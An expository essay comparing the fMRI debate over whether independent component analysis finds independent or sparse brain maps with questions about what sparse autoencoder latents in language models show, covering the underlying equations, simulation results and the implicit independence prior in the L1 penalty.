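# What neuroimaging debates about decomposition imply for claims about sparse autoencoder features

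## How brain scans and language-model activations are split into components

Independent component analysis (ICA) and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split a large table of measurements into components that add back up to it. Neuroscientists apply ICA to brain scans, where each component is a pattern of activity across the brain. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of neural networks, apply SAEs to the numbers a language model computes as it reads text. They hope each component will correspond to something the model represents, such as legal vocabulary or words beginning with W. Researchers don't specify in advance what either method should find. This is much of the methods' appeal, but it is also why neuroscientists have argued since the late 1990s over whether the components are real units of brain activity or products of the arithmetic. Interpretability researchers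 now have much the same argument about SAEs. The older debate can inform the newer one if the parts of a brain scan are matched correctly to the parts of a language model, but the most obvious way to match them is wrong.

### What a scanner records, and how ICA splits it

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks the flow of oxygen-rich blood, which increases where brain tissue has been active. The scanner divides the brain into thousands of small blocks, called voxels, and records a number for each one every few seconds. Blood flow responds slowly, peaking five to eight seconds after a stimulus, so the recording is a blurred measure of nerve cell activity.

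McKeown, Makeig and colleagues were the first to apply ICA to fMRI data, in *Analysis of fMRI Data by Blind Separation Into Independent Spatial Components* (1998). In each six-minute run, most of their volunteers alternated every 40 seconds between naming the colour of a rectangle and naming the ink colour of a word that spelled a different colour. Each run gave about 144 time points. Scans of this kind cover some 5,000 to 25,000 voxels. Task-related changes typically make up less than 10% of the signal in a voxel, and much of the rest comes from head movement, pulse, scanner noise and drifting attention.

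The usual model treats this mess as a sum. Write X(t,v) for the signal at time t in voxel v. Then

X(t,v) = Σ_l M_l(t) C_l(v), with l running from 1 to L.

Each component l consists of a spatial map C_l, which gives every voxel a fixed weight, and a time course M_l, which describes how the whole map rises and falls during the scan. The model order L is the number of components the analyst chooses to extract. Blood flow saturates at high amplitudes, so the components' contributions don't strictly add, but Daubechies, Roussos and colleagues (2009), in *Independent component analysis for brain fMRI does not select for independence*, judge the linear model remarkably effective.

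The equation alone can't determine the components, because it has infinitely many solutions. Given any maps and time courses that fit, you can mix the maps with an invertible matrix, undo the mixing in the time courses, and get a new set that fits exactly as well. Choosing one solution requires an extra assumption. Spatial ICA, the most common form of ICA for fMRI, assumes that the maps are statistically independent across voxels, meaning that a voxel's value in one map carries no information about its value in another. This is a much stronger condition than zero correlation. If one map is active in 10% of the brain's voxels and another in 20%, independence requires the second map to be active in 20% of the first map's active voxels, so that the two overlap in 2% of the brain's voxels.

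In practice the analysis has three steps.

1. **Reduce.** Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the data vary most, and the analyst keeps the top L of them. The reduction can be drastic: *Task-specific network interactions across key cognitive domains* describes a study that went from about 1,319 time points per session to 49 dimensions.
2. **Whiten.** The analyst rescales what remains so that every dimension has variance one and no two dimensions correlate.
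3. **Rotate.** The algorithm turns the axes of the whitened data until the maps are as independent as it can make them.

The third step is a rotation because rotating whitened data leaves its covariance unchanged. Let Z be the whitened data, with L rows and V columns (one per voxel), so that ZZᵀ/V is the identity matrix. For any rotation Q, the rotated data QZ have covariance QZZᵀQᵀ/V = QQᵀ, which is again the identity. Variances and correlations therefore give no basis for choosing one rotation over another. In *Probabilistic Independent Component Analysis for Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, Beckmann and Smith start from a full statistical model and likewise find that, after whitening, the only unknown left in the mixing matrix is one orthogonal matrix.

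ICA chooses among rotations using the shape of the distributions. Sums of independent signals tend to look more Gaussian (bell-shaped) than the signals themselves, so an algorithm can unmix them by searching for the rotation whose map values look least Gaussian. FastICA, one of the two standard algorithms, does this directly. The other, Infomax, passes the candidate maps through an S-shaped function and maximises the entropy of the result. If the sources are Gaussian, the search fails because rotation doesn't change their joint distribution. But if at most one source is Gaussian, the sources are independent, and the analyst knows how many there are, the answer is unique up to the order and scale of the components.

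### How a sparse autoencoder splits activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer, it computes a list of d numbers for each token, called the activation vector. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) studies Pythia-410M, a small model in which d is 1,024. The numbers are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

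An SAE is a network with one hidden layer that learns to copy activation vectors from its input to its output. For an activation vector a, it computes

z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It turns the d numbers of a into m numbers, the entries of z, and the function σ sets negative values to zero. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation â as a weighted sum of the columns of W_dec. Each of the m hidden units is a latent. It has an activation on every token (its entry in z) and a decoder vector (its column in W_dec), and m is the dictionary size. In the classic version, training minimises

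‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, adds up the sizes of the latents' activations and so pushes most of them to zero. Gradient descent can't directly minimise the number of active latents, because that count has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that an SAE could lower the L1 penalty without becoming any sparser, by shrinking all its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate. Designers prevent this by fixing the length of the decoder vectors at one. The L1 penalty also makes activations too small even when a latent clearly applies, which led to other designs. A top-k SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest activations on each token and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each latent.

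In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU SAEs on a Qwen3 model, with dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 latents and a target average of 80 or 160 active latents per token. A target of 80 in the 16,000-latent dictionary means that, on average, one latent in 200 is active per token.

An SAE usually has a hidden layer several times wider than its input. More familiar autoencoders compress their input through a narrow hidden layer and, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*, behave much like PCA. The superposition hypothesis motivates the SAE's extra width. It holds that a model may represent many more things than it has dimensions by giving each one a direction nearly at right angles to the others. Interference between these directions stays tolerable if only a few are in use at once. Barez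 and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary methods can return readable latents even where there is no superposition.

The word "feature" causes much confusion in this literature. Peng and colleagues use it for the activation of a hidden unit in an SAE, while others use it for something in the language model. The glossary of *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls the first a latent, defined as "a learned feature of the SAE rather than a feature of the data". Barez and colleagues define a feature in the second sense as a structure in the model's activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Under these definitions, training an SAE produces latents, but it takes evidence to show that they correspond to features. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that activations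 are sparse sums of unknown "ground truth" vectors g_j, and sought a dictionary in which every g_j has some learned vector f_k close to it, but nobody has a list of the g_j to check the dictionary against.

### Lining up the two equations

Arrange a scan as a matrix X with T rows, one per time point, and V columns, one per voxel. The ICA model becomes

X ≈ M C, with M of shape T × L and C of shape L × V.

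Now take it one column at a time. Column v is the whole recording from one voxel, a vector of T numbers, and the model builds it as a weighted sum of time courses:

x_v ≈ Σ_l C_l(v) m_l,

where m_l is the l-th column of M. Beckmann and Smith set up their model this way, with one vector equation per voxel plus a mean and a noise term.

For the SAE, put the activation vectors of N tokens side by side as the columns of a matrix A with d rows. Leaving aside the constant b_dec, which does the job of the mean in the ICA model,

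A ≈ D Z, with D of shape d × m and Z of shape m × N.

Here D is the decoder matrix W_dec, and column n is the activation vector of one token:

a_n ≈ Σ_j z_j(n) d_j.

The two column equations have the same form. Each uses one fixed set of vectors for all samples, and only the weights vary. Matching the equations term by term shows which quantities in one field correspond to which in the other.

| Spatial ICA of fMRI | SAE on a language model | Size |
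|---|---|---|
| Voxel (one sample) | Token (one sample) | V samples; N samples |
| Time point | Activation coordinate | T; d |
| Spatial map, a row of C | A latent's activations over the corpus, a row of Z | V numbers; N numbers |
| Time course, a column of M | Decoder vector, a column of D | T numbers; d numbers |
| Model order | Dictionary size | L; m |

A spatial map, the brain image with coloured patches often shown in fMRI papers, corresponds to where in a corpus a latent fires. The time course corresponds to the direction the latent writes into activation space.

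In spatial ICA, a voxel is a sample (a column of X), so it corresponds to a token rather than to a neuron, which is a coordinate (a row of A). A brain map confined to a few voxels is therefore the counterpart of a latent that fires on few tokens. Voxels and neurons are easy to confuse because both are places in a physical or simulated system and both are numerous. Someone who matches them will take a sparse brain map to be the counterpart of a decoder vector that involves only a few neurons, but SAE training does not favour such vectors.

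Temporal ICA matches the SAE setup because it treats time points as samples and voxels as coordinates, then looks for independent time courses. Calhoun, Eichele and colleagues (2012) note in *Decomposing the brain* that this orientation better allows one brain region to take part in several independent interactions. *BrainExplore* (2025) describes an SAE trained on fMRI data, with about 10,000 measured brain responses and 120,000 predicted ones as samples. Voxels again take the place of a language model's neurons. Most of the fMRI debate was about spatial ICA, however, where voxels correspond to an SAE's training samples instead.

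In *ICA Lens* (2026), Liu and Han applied ICA to a million activation vectors from each of three small language models. They treated tokens as the samples, as neuroscientists treat voxels, and whitened and rotated the data in the same way. They then compared each ICA direction with the decoder vectors of public SAEs for the same layer. Most had a moderately similar nearest neighbour. For three GPT-2 components that Liu and Han list as low, middling and high cases, the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.10, 0.44 and 0.75. In the low case, the neighbouring latent was inactive on the text where the ICA component was strongest. The two methods can evidently produce related but different components even though they use the same equation.

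Part of the reason is that ICA and SAEs constrain different things. ICA compares whole rows of C over all voxels at once. An SAE's penalty applies to each column of Z, token by token, and can be low even when the latents' firing is strongly dependent, so long as few fire together. The two methods also compute weights from data differently. Spatial ICA extracts no more components than there are time points, so a single linear unmixing matrix can recover the maps. When an SAE has more latents than dimensions, many different z produce the same reconstruction, and sparsity is needed to select among them.

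### Three things "we found a component" can mean

The weakest claim about a component is that it helps compress the data, meaning that a few components can reconstruct the measurements with little error. For ICA, low reconstruction error is almost no evidence about any single component. McKeown and colleagues extracted 144 components from 144 time points, so their reconstruction was perfect, as it would have been with any invertible unmixing matrix. When PCA is run before ICA, reconstruction error depends on which dimensions the analyst kept, and every rotation within them gives the same error. The method that compresses best also isn't always the best guide to what the brain was doing. PCA captures the most variance in the fewest components, but in the session McKeown and colleagues used to compare the methods, ICA's best component followed the alternation of tasks more closely than PCA's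 did.

Reconstructing activations well from a few active latents is an achievement for an SAE, since most dictionaries would fail at it, but it doesn't establish what the reconstruction is good for. He et al. measured both the share of activation variance that their SAEs captured and how much the language model's predictions worsened when reconstructions replaced the original activations. Allowing more active latents per token barely changed the share of variance captured but generally reduced the harm to predictions. Some of what the model uses to make predictions must therefore lie in parts of the activation that contribute little variance.

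A stronger claim is that the component recurs in a second run of the algorithm, a second scan, another person or another training seed. Rerunning the algorithm on the same data checks whether its results are consistent, while scanning the same volunteer again also checks whether the pattern was peculiar to one session. McKeown and colleagues had each volunteer repeat the task, and the maps and time courses of the task-related components were consistent between the two trials.

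Calling two components "the same" requires a definition, because each component has two parts. For an SAE latent, these are its decoder vector and its pattern of firing across tokens. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder vectors and never fire together, or fire in perfect proportion and have decoder vectors at right angles. The first case would occur if one latent were split into two copies with the same decoder vector, one firing only on the original's fiction tokens and the other only on the rest. The fMRI equivalent is two components with the same time course and maps that don't overlap.

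Finding a component in many scans also doesn't show that it is a unit of the brain, which is the claim most people care about. Head movement, for example, turns up in scan after scan.

That last claim is that the system uses the component as a unit in its own processing. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly interpret latents this way and describes how to test that interpretation. The experimenter inserts the SAE into the language model and adds back the reconstruction error, so that the model's output is unchanged. The experimenter then sets one latent to zero and observes how the output changes. Cunningham and colleagues ran a similar test on a latent that fires on apostrophes. Removing it mainly lowered the probability the model assigned to "s" as the next token, as expected if the model relies on that direction to complete possessives and contractions.

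An experimenter cannot delete a component from a living brain and rerun the trial, so fMRI researchers have had to rely on weaker evidence that the brain uses a component, such as a time course that follows the task. Interpretability researchers can run this test on a model, which gives them much better evidence, but a change in output doesn't show that the component is a whole unit. Removing a latent that covers half of a real unit would also change the output. Barez and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but it may be one of several structures involved, or a fragment of a larger one.

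Researchers in both fields often use evidence for one of these claims to support another. Asking the same questions about a brain component and an SAE latent can expose this error. What property does the algorithm optimize in practice, and is it the one the method is named for? What happens to the component when the analyst doubles the number of components? Does it reappear when the analysis is repeated, and by what measure of similarity? Would the same procedure have produced an equally convincing component from head movement or an untrained network? Did the person who labeled the component test that label on new data? What intervention on the brain or network would show that the label is wrong?

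## Independence or sparsity in ICA of brain scans

Independent component analysis (ICA) is named for the statistical independence it is meant to find. Daubechies and colleagues argued in 2009 that the two standard algorithms, Infomax and FastICA, succeed because brain maps are sparse, with only a few voxels active in each. Four years later, a group of ICA specialists replied that the algorithms do look for independence. Much of the disagreement arises because four properties of the maps tend to occur together.

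### Four properties that are easy to confuse

Independence is a property of two or more maps. Formally, maps C₁ and C₂ are independent if, for a voxel picked at random and any ranges of values,

Prob(a ≤ C₁ ≤ b | c ≤ C₂ ≤ d) = Prob(a ≤ C₁ ≤ b).

If C₁ takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often and C₂ is its square, the two are uncorrelated but not independent, because C₁ determines C₂. Mutual information measures how far a set of maps departs from independence, and it is zero only when the maps are independent.

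Sparsity is a property of a single map. A map is B-sparse if at most B of its values differ from zero, where B is much smaller than the number of voxels. The definition depends on what counts as zero, and that choice matters a good deal.

Two maps are spatially separated when no voxel is active in both. Such maps are dependent, because a voxel that is active in one must be inactive in the other. But the dependence is slight when both maps are small. Two independent maps that each cover 1% of the brain would share only 0.01% of its voxels, so removing the overlap hardly changes them. The usual informal defence of ICA for brain scans was therefore that sparse, well-separated maps are nearly independent.

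Non-Gaussianity is a property of the histogram of a map's values. A common measure is excess kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviation from the mean, divided by the squared variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian. Histograms with a sharp peak and heavy tails have positive excess kurtosis and are called super-Gaussian, while flat or two-humped histograms usually have negative excess kurtosis and are called sub-Gaussian. Varoquaux, Keller and colleagues (2010), in *ICA-Based Sparse Features Recovery from fMRI Datasets*, point out that a sparse map is strongly super-Gaussian, since most of its values are zero and a few are large.

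The converse doesn't hold. Take a map that is simply on in a fraction p of voxels and off in the rest. Its excess kurtosis is

1/(p(1 − p)) − 6.

The excess kurtosis is about 15 at p = 5%, passes through zero near p = 21%, and is −1.5 at p = 1/3. But the formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p, so a map that is active in 95% of voxels is as far from Gaussian as one that is active in 5%.

ICA ties non-Gaussianity closely to independence. Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz and Adalı (2017), in *Enhancing ICA Performance by Exploiting Sparsity*, write the mutual information of the maps y_n that an unmixing matrix W extracts from data x as

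Σ_n H(y_n) − log|det W| − H(x),

where H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the data are already white and W is a rotation, the second term is zero and the third doesn't depend on W. Minimising mutual information then means minimising the summed entropies of the individual maps. Among distributions with the same variance, the Gaussian has the highest entropy, so the most independent rotation is also the one whose maps are, in total, furthest from Gaussian. Hyvärinen (2013), in *Independent component analysis*, accordingly describes the goal of ICA as components that are both maximally independent and non-Gaussian.

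But entropy is hard to estimate, so the popular algorithms use substitutes. The version of FastICA in this dispute uses kurtosis. Infomax by default compares each map with a fixed heavy-tailed distribution. These substitutes work when the real maps have suitable histograms, and most of the dispute is about what happens when they don't.

### Boxes on a grid

To find out what the algorithms respond to, Daubechies and colleagues built artificial data in which they controlled the overlap exactly. Two components share a grid of 100 by 100 cells, which stand for voxels. The first has an active box of 1,500 cells and the second a box of 2,000. Active cells take random values centred on 2, and background cells take random values centred on −1. The boxes overlap in 300 cells. Since

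300/1,500 = 2,000/10,000 = 1/5,

a cell inside the first box is exactly as likely to lie in the second box as a cell picked from anywhere on the grid. The components are therefore independent. Each algorithm received two different mixtures of them and had to recover the originals.

The experimenters varied whether the boxes overlapped and how widely the active values spread around 2. Infomax and FastICA led to the same conclusion in all four cases.

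| Position of the boxes | Active values as spread out as the background | Active values half as spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of 300 cells (independent) | Separated | Not separated |
| No overlap (dependent) | Separated | Separated |

In the failed case, each recovered component contained a faint trace of the other component's box. The algorithms had failed on independent components and succeeded on dependent ones. Daubechies and colleagues then tried a slower ICA algorithm that learns the shape of each component's distribution instead of assuming it. It separated the independent boxes and did worse on the disjoint ones, as expected of a method that really searches for independence.

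Next they slid the second box diagonally across the first in small steps, with 99 random versions at each position. They did this for three sizes of box. The small boxes covered 4% and 5% of the grid, the medium ones 15% and 20%, and the large ones 48% and 50%. Every size had one position at which the boxes were exactly independent. The large boxes shared 2,400 cells at that position, so components can be independent without being sparse or separate.

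Both algorithms recovered the small boxes at every position, even with a large overlap. With medium and large boxes, FastICA did best at the independent position, while Infomax succeeded only when the boxes barely overlapped. FastICA was therefore somewhat sensitive to independence. But size mattered much more than independence for both algorithms, and Daubechies and colleagues took size as a measure of sparsity.

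### Wedges in the visual field

The same group also analysed real scans, including a set from an older experiment in which volunteers looked at pictures from eight categories, such as faces, houses and shoes. The categories evoke heavily overlapping patterns in one part of the cortex, so their maps are very unlikely to be independent. On the original recordings, neither FastICA nor Infomax separated the categories, and each produced a single component that followed the pictures in general. The group then cut up the recordings and joined the pieces so that each new series contained only one category. Maps from these series identified the category in held-out data with 82% accuracy for FastICA and 89% for Infomax, compared with 96% in the original study. ICA can evidently capture fine spatial detail in maps that are not independent, though here the experimenters had already separated the categories.

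The second experiment imitated the boxes in visual cortex. Three volunteers were scanned while they watched two flashing checkerboard wedges, each covering 120° of a disk. Visual cortex preserves the layout of the visual field, so wedges that overlap on the screen activate overlapping patches of brain. In one arrangement the wedges shared 40°, which made them independent within the disk because 40/120 = 120/360. In a second they didn't overlap, and in a third they shared more than 40°. Both wedges switched on and off over a 56-second cycle, with the second wedge lagging by one eighth, one quarter or three eighths of a cycle. Separate runs showed which voxels responded to each wedge alone, and these voxels served as the correct answer.

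The experimenters also ran ICA on three sets of voxels: the region that responded to the full disk, the whole brain, and a set in between. A wedge that fills a third of the disk region fills a far smaller share of the brain. As the region grows, the wedge's map becomes sparser, and wedges that were independent within the disk region are no longer independent. The group scored the results with ROC curves. These plot the share of active voxels that a map correctly includes against the share of inactive voxels it wrongly includes, as the threshold for calling a voxel active varies.

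Within the disk region, ICA recovered the independent wedges only marginally better than the others. Overlap also made little difference, although results for the largest overlap varied considerably among the three volunteers. Although the scoring favoured the smallest region, enlarging the region improved results in most conditions, slightly more for Infomax than for FastICA. Daubechies and colleagues concluded that independence is the wrong mathematical framework for separating fMRI signals, and that researchers should design algorithms to look for sparse or separate components directly.

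### How a heavy-tailed prior becomes an L1 penalty

Daubechies and colleagues support this conclusion with a derivation that links ICA to sparse methods. Infomax and FastICA work well when the values in each map follow a distribution of the form

p(u) = K exp(−α|u|^γ), with γ ≠ 2.

Setting γ = 2 gives a Gaussian, and smaller values of γ give heavier tails. Suppose we treat this distribution as a prior, a statement of which map values are likely before we see any data. Suppose also that the scan is a sum of components plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability of the maps given the data is proportional to

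exp(−Σ_{t,v} [X(t,v) − Σ_l M_l(t) C_l(v)]² / 2σ²) × exp(−α Σ_{l,v} |C_l(v)|^γ).

The most probable maps make this product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm and multiplying by 2σ² turns the task into minimising

Σ_{t,v} [X(t,v) − Σ_l M_l(t) C_l(v)]² + 2σ²α Σ_{l,v} |C_l(v)|^γ.

With γ = 1, the second term adds up the absolute values in the maps. This is an L1 penalty of strength λ = 2σ²α, the same kind of penalty as in the classic SAE loss. With γ = 2, the second term is a sum of squares, which is the same for every rotation.

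Infomax uses almost the same penalty. By default it assumes a logistic distribution, whose negative log density approaches |u| as u moves away from zero. Among rotations of white data, it therefore picks roughly the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This is good evidence that default Infomax has a built-in preference for sparse maps. But the prior in the derivation multiplies one factor for each map at each voxel, which assumes that the maps are independent. The L1 penalty comes from assuming independence and heavy tails together, so the derivation can't show that sparsity should replace independence.

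### The reply from ICA specialists

In *Independent Component Analysis for Brain fMRI Does Indeed Select for Maximal Independence*, Calhoun, Potluru and colleagues (2013) first objected that the box simulations treated the active cells alone as the source. Daubechies and colleagues had matched the distribution of those cells to the one that Infomax assumes, and called the result optimal for detection. But ICA has to recover the whole map, whose histogram combines active and background cells. For the medium and large boxes, in the version of the test that the algorithms failed, this histogram has two humps and an excess kurtosis close to zero. Infomax is designed for sources with one peak and heavy tails, and FastICA relies on kurtosis, so both have little basis for separating the components, however independent they are.

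This explains the odd failure in the first set of tests. With the narrower spread of active values, the medium boxes have excess kurtosis of 0.26 and 0.09. With the wider spread, the same formulas give about 0.8 and 0.6. The components were independent in both cases, but they were clearly non-Gaussian only with the wider spread.

It also means that changing the size of a box changes both its sparsity and its kurtosis. To isolate the effect of the histogram, Calhoun and colleagues kept the sources independent and drew their values from the blended distributions of the original boxes. They generated 100 sets of sources, each with its own random mixing matrix, whereas the original study used one fixed matrix. They also added a very large box at the size where kurtosis peaks, which is about 95% of the grid.

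They tested the two default algorithms, a version of Infomax meant for sub-Gaussian sources, and ICA-EBM, which adapts to many shapes of distribution. They scored the results by inter-symbol interference (ISI), which runs from 0 for perfect separation to 1, and counted anything below 0.1 as good.

| Box size (share of grid) | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax, default | Infomax, sub-Gaussian | ICA-EBM |
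|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (4%, 5%) | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.038 | 0.023 | 0.950 | 0.039 |
| Medium (15%, 20%) | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.146 | 0.743 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Large (48%, 50%) | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.310 | 0.924 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| Very large (about 95%) | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.976 | 0.015 |

ICA-EBM separated the sources at every size. The sub-Gaussian Infomax handled the large boxes well, so an algorithm with the right assumption could separate them. Both default algorithms did best on the very large box, which has the fewest inactive cells. Calhoun and colleagues take this to directly contradict the claim that the algorithms select for sparsity.

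That goes a little too far, because the very large box is the least sparse case only if zero means the background level. ICA of fMRI usually subtracts the mean first. After that step, most cells in the very large box are close to zero and a few background cells stand out, so the map is sparse relative to the mean. Calhoun and colleagues themselves show that the sparsity of these maps depends on the choice of origin. Their result rules out the idea that default ICA needs few active cells, but default ICA may still favor maps in which few cells lie far from the average, which is close to what heavy tails means.

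Calhoun and colleagues also disputed a second example from the 2009 paper. Daubechies and colleagues had used Gaussian random numbers to generate a cloud of points, each lying mostly along one of two directions. Both algorithms found the two directions. Since ICA can't separate Gaussian sources, sparsity seemed to explain the success. Calhoun and colleagues replied that each source in this example mixes a wide Gaussian with one ten times narrower. Such a mixture has a sharp peak and heavy tails, and they measured excess kurtosis above 3 for both sources. They are right that the sources aren't Gaussian. But the sources are dependent, since one tends to be small when the other is large, so the example does show ICA recovering dependent sources.

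Calhoun and colleagues reran the simulations but not the wedge experiment, so their reply offers less evidence about real scans. They attribute the popularity of Infomax and FastICA largely to the fact that both are defaults in fMRI software. They also note that other researchers had already applied more flexible algorithms to fMRI successfully, and that the 2009 paper gave no results to support its remark that a flexible algorithm did poorly on fMRI data.

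### What survives of the argument

The case for sparsity rests on five claims, which fare differently.

1. **Infomax and FastICA work well on brain scans.** Nobody in the exchange disputes this, although Calhoun and colleagues think newer algorithms work better.
2. **Brain maps aren't truly independent.** Daubechies and colleagues see no physical reason why they should be. The reply doesn't need them to be, because it defends only the claim that ICA finds *maximally* independent sources. Some rotation of the data is always the most independent one available, even if none of the rotations gives independent maps.
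3. **The algorithms can fail on independent components and succeed on dependent ones.** This is true, and Calhoun and colleagues say ICA researchers already knew it. Near-Gaussian histograms explain the failure. They don't explain why the same algorithms separated the disjoint medium boxes, whose histograms are identical to those of the boxes they failed on. Calhoun and colleagues tested only independent sources, so this result stands.
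4. **Success depends on sparsity.** The box simulations can't establish this, because size changed kurtosis along with sparsity.
5. **The wedge experiment confirms it in real brains.** Here the same confound returns. An on/off map that fills a third of the disk region has an excess kurtosis of −1.5, which is the wrong sign for default Infomax. In a region where the map fills 5% of the voxels, the figure is about 15. Noise would shrink both numbers, but enlarging the region should still have moved the maps towards the shape Infomax assumes. This may be why Infomax gained slightly more than FastICA. A larger region also gives ICA more voxels to learn from.

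The conclusion that ICA selects for sparsity *instead of* independence therefore fails. But an algorithm's success still doesn't confirm the assumption it is named after. Default Infomax and FastICA work well on maps whose histograms have a sharp peak and heavy tails. Sparse brain maps have such histograms whether or not they are independent. If ICA returns a sensible map of visual cortex, this shows that the map's histogram suited the algorithm, but shows little about whether the brain's activity patterns are independent.

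The two camps were also closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Varoquaux and colleagues wrote in 2010 that ICA applied to data from sparse sources amounts to sparse coding. Tülay Adalı, who signed the 2013 reply, also co-wrote the 2017 paper with Boukouvalas, which calls Infomax a "sparsity favoring" algorithm and links its popularity to the sparse distributions of fMRI maps.

### Later comparisons of ICA with sparse methods

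Boukouvalas and colleagues combined independence and sparsity by adding an L1 penalty to the mutual information that ICA-EBM minimises. In simulations, the penalty helped when the sources were very sparse, but plain ICA-EBM did better as they became less sparse. On artificial fMRI-like maps with little noise, the new algorithm clearly beat plain ICA-EBM. Both versions of Infomax they tried matched the new algorithm without a penalty, because the simulated maps happened to fit the distribution that Infomax assumes.

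Other researchers compared ICA with dictionary learning, which imposes sparsity directly and does not require independence. *Machine learning for neuroimaging with scikit-learn* describes L1 dictionary maps as more compact than ICA maps, which cover the whole brain until an analyst applies a threshold.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Comparisons of Sparse Dictionary Learning and Independent Component Analysis*, tested how well each method recovers known networks from artificial scans. They scored each recovered map by the number of voxels it shared with the true map, divided by the number of voxels in either map. When the true networks overlapped by less than 15%, four ICA algorithms averaged between 87% and 92%, and two dictionary learning methods averaged 80% and 84%. When some of the overlaps reached 70%, ICA fell to between 18% and 39%, while the dictionary methods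 scored 45%. With overlaps of 30% to 90%, ICA scored between 5% and 29%, and the dictionary methods scored 51% and 54%.

The whitening step accounts for at least part of this collapse. It forces the recovered maps to be uncorrelated, but two maps that share most of their voxels are strongly correlated, so no rotation can recover both intact. The independence constraint therefore does matter when maps overlap heavily. The wedge experiment found little effect of overlap, but it involved only two target maps and three volunteers.

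The comparison's results for sparsity are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues tested K-SVD, a dictionary method that caps the number of components each voxel can belong to. On one set of overlapping networks, K-SVD scored 18%, below all four ICA algorithms. The networks in the low-overlap test came from ICA software, which may have helped ICA there.

With real scans nobody knows the true maps, so researchers have to judge a decomposition by its usefulness. In *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, Xie, Douglas and colleagues used eight algorithms to decompose each of 304 scans from 51 people in a smoking study. The algorithms included ICA, sparse coding and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative values and so can't represent decreases in signal. They then trained classifiers to tell from the components' time courses whether the person was watching a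 video, listening to audio or resting.

With 20 components and a support vector machine as the classifier, L1 sparse coding reached 74% accuracy, K-SVD 70%, the four kinds of ICA 64% to 67%, and NMF 63%. Xie and colleagues read this as support for sparse coding. But L1 sparse coding's lead over ICA depended on the classifier. With random forests instead, L1 sparse coding scored 71% and FastICA 72%. With random forests and 50 components, K-SVD scored 77%, FastICA 75%, and L1 sparse coding 69%.

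Xie and colleagues also tested whether sparsity itself explained the better predictions. After they controlled for the choice of algorithm, scans with sparser maps still gave better predictions. But when they added measures of how strongly the maps covered grey matter, white matter and cerebrospinal fluid, the liquid around the brain, sparsity no longer had a significant effect. Maps with high values in the fluid predicted worse. The fluid contains no nerve cells, so signal there is probably noise. Sparser maps may have done better simply because they excluded more of this noise, which Xie and colleagues accept as a possible explanation.

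*The role of diversity in data‐driven analysis of multi‐subject fMRI data* compares four ICA algorithms with one dictionary-learning algorithm on scans of people with schizophrenia and healthy volunteers. It scores them on several measures, including the frequencies in the time courses and the pattern of connections between networks. No algorithm came first on every measure, so the best choice depended on the purpose of the analysis, though the popular Infomax algorithm never came first.

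## What a sparsity penalty assumes about features in a language model

Daubechies and colleagues argued that independence, the property ICA is named for, does not explain its success on brain scans. This criticism doesn't apply directly to SAEs, which are named for sparsity and explicitly trained for it. But SAEs share the more general problem that an algorithm can return sensible components even if its assumption about the system it analyses is false.

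Whoever trains an SAE decides how sparse its latents will be. A top-k SAE with k set to 80 describes each token with at most 80 active latents, whatever happens inside the language model. If the model represents some property on half of all tokens, the SAE might split that property among many latents that each fire on a few kinds of token, and a reader might find each one easy to describe. Interpretable, rarely active latents therefore don't show that the model's own features are rarely active.

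The fMRI dispute showed that sparsity matters in independent component analysis, and the usual sparse autoencoder similarly assumes independence as well as sparsity.

### The independence assumption inside the L1 penalty

Daubechies and colleagues derived an L1 penalty from a prior in which brain maps are independent and heavy-tailed. The same steps work in reverse. Write x for the activation vector of one token and D for the decoder matrix. Leaving out the bias, minimising the classic SAE loss is the same as maximising

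exp(−‖x − Dz‖²) × Π_j exp(−λ|z_j|).

The first factor again represents Gaussian noise. The other factors form a prior, with one factor for each latent, so the prior treats the latents as independent. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) uses the same kind of prior and describes sparse coding as closely related to ICA.

Training sums the loss over tokens, so the prior also treats tokens as independent. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, point out that this implies the same distribution of active latents at every position in a text. Their measurements on two language models conflict with that. Activations later in a text occupied more dimensions, and the 500 preceding tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation.

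Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, make the same argument about vision models, which divide an image into patches. Shuffling the patches leaves the SAE's loss unchanged, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. Standard spatial ICA has the same limitation, since shuffling the voxels would only shuffle the maps. Mencattini and colleagues added a term to the loss that favours similar latents on neighbouring patches. The new SAE recovered known concepts better than standard ones in 288 of 300 synthetic settings. They built spatial dependence into the synthetic data, which gave their method an advantage, but its latents also matched concepts better on activations from a real vision model.

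The sparsity penalty acts as a prior, a preference that data can override. An SAE can still learn latents that often fire together, whereas ICA's whitening step forces the recovered maps to be uncorrelated. The penalty leads to the wrong features when a dictionary other than the model's true features reconstructs the data equally well with fewer latents active at once.

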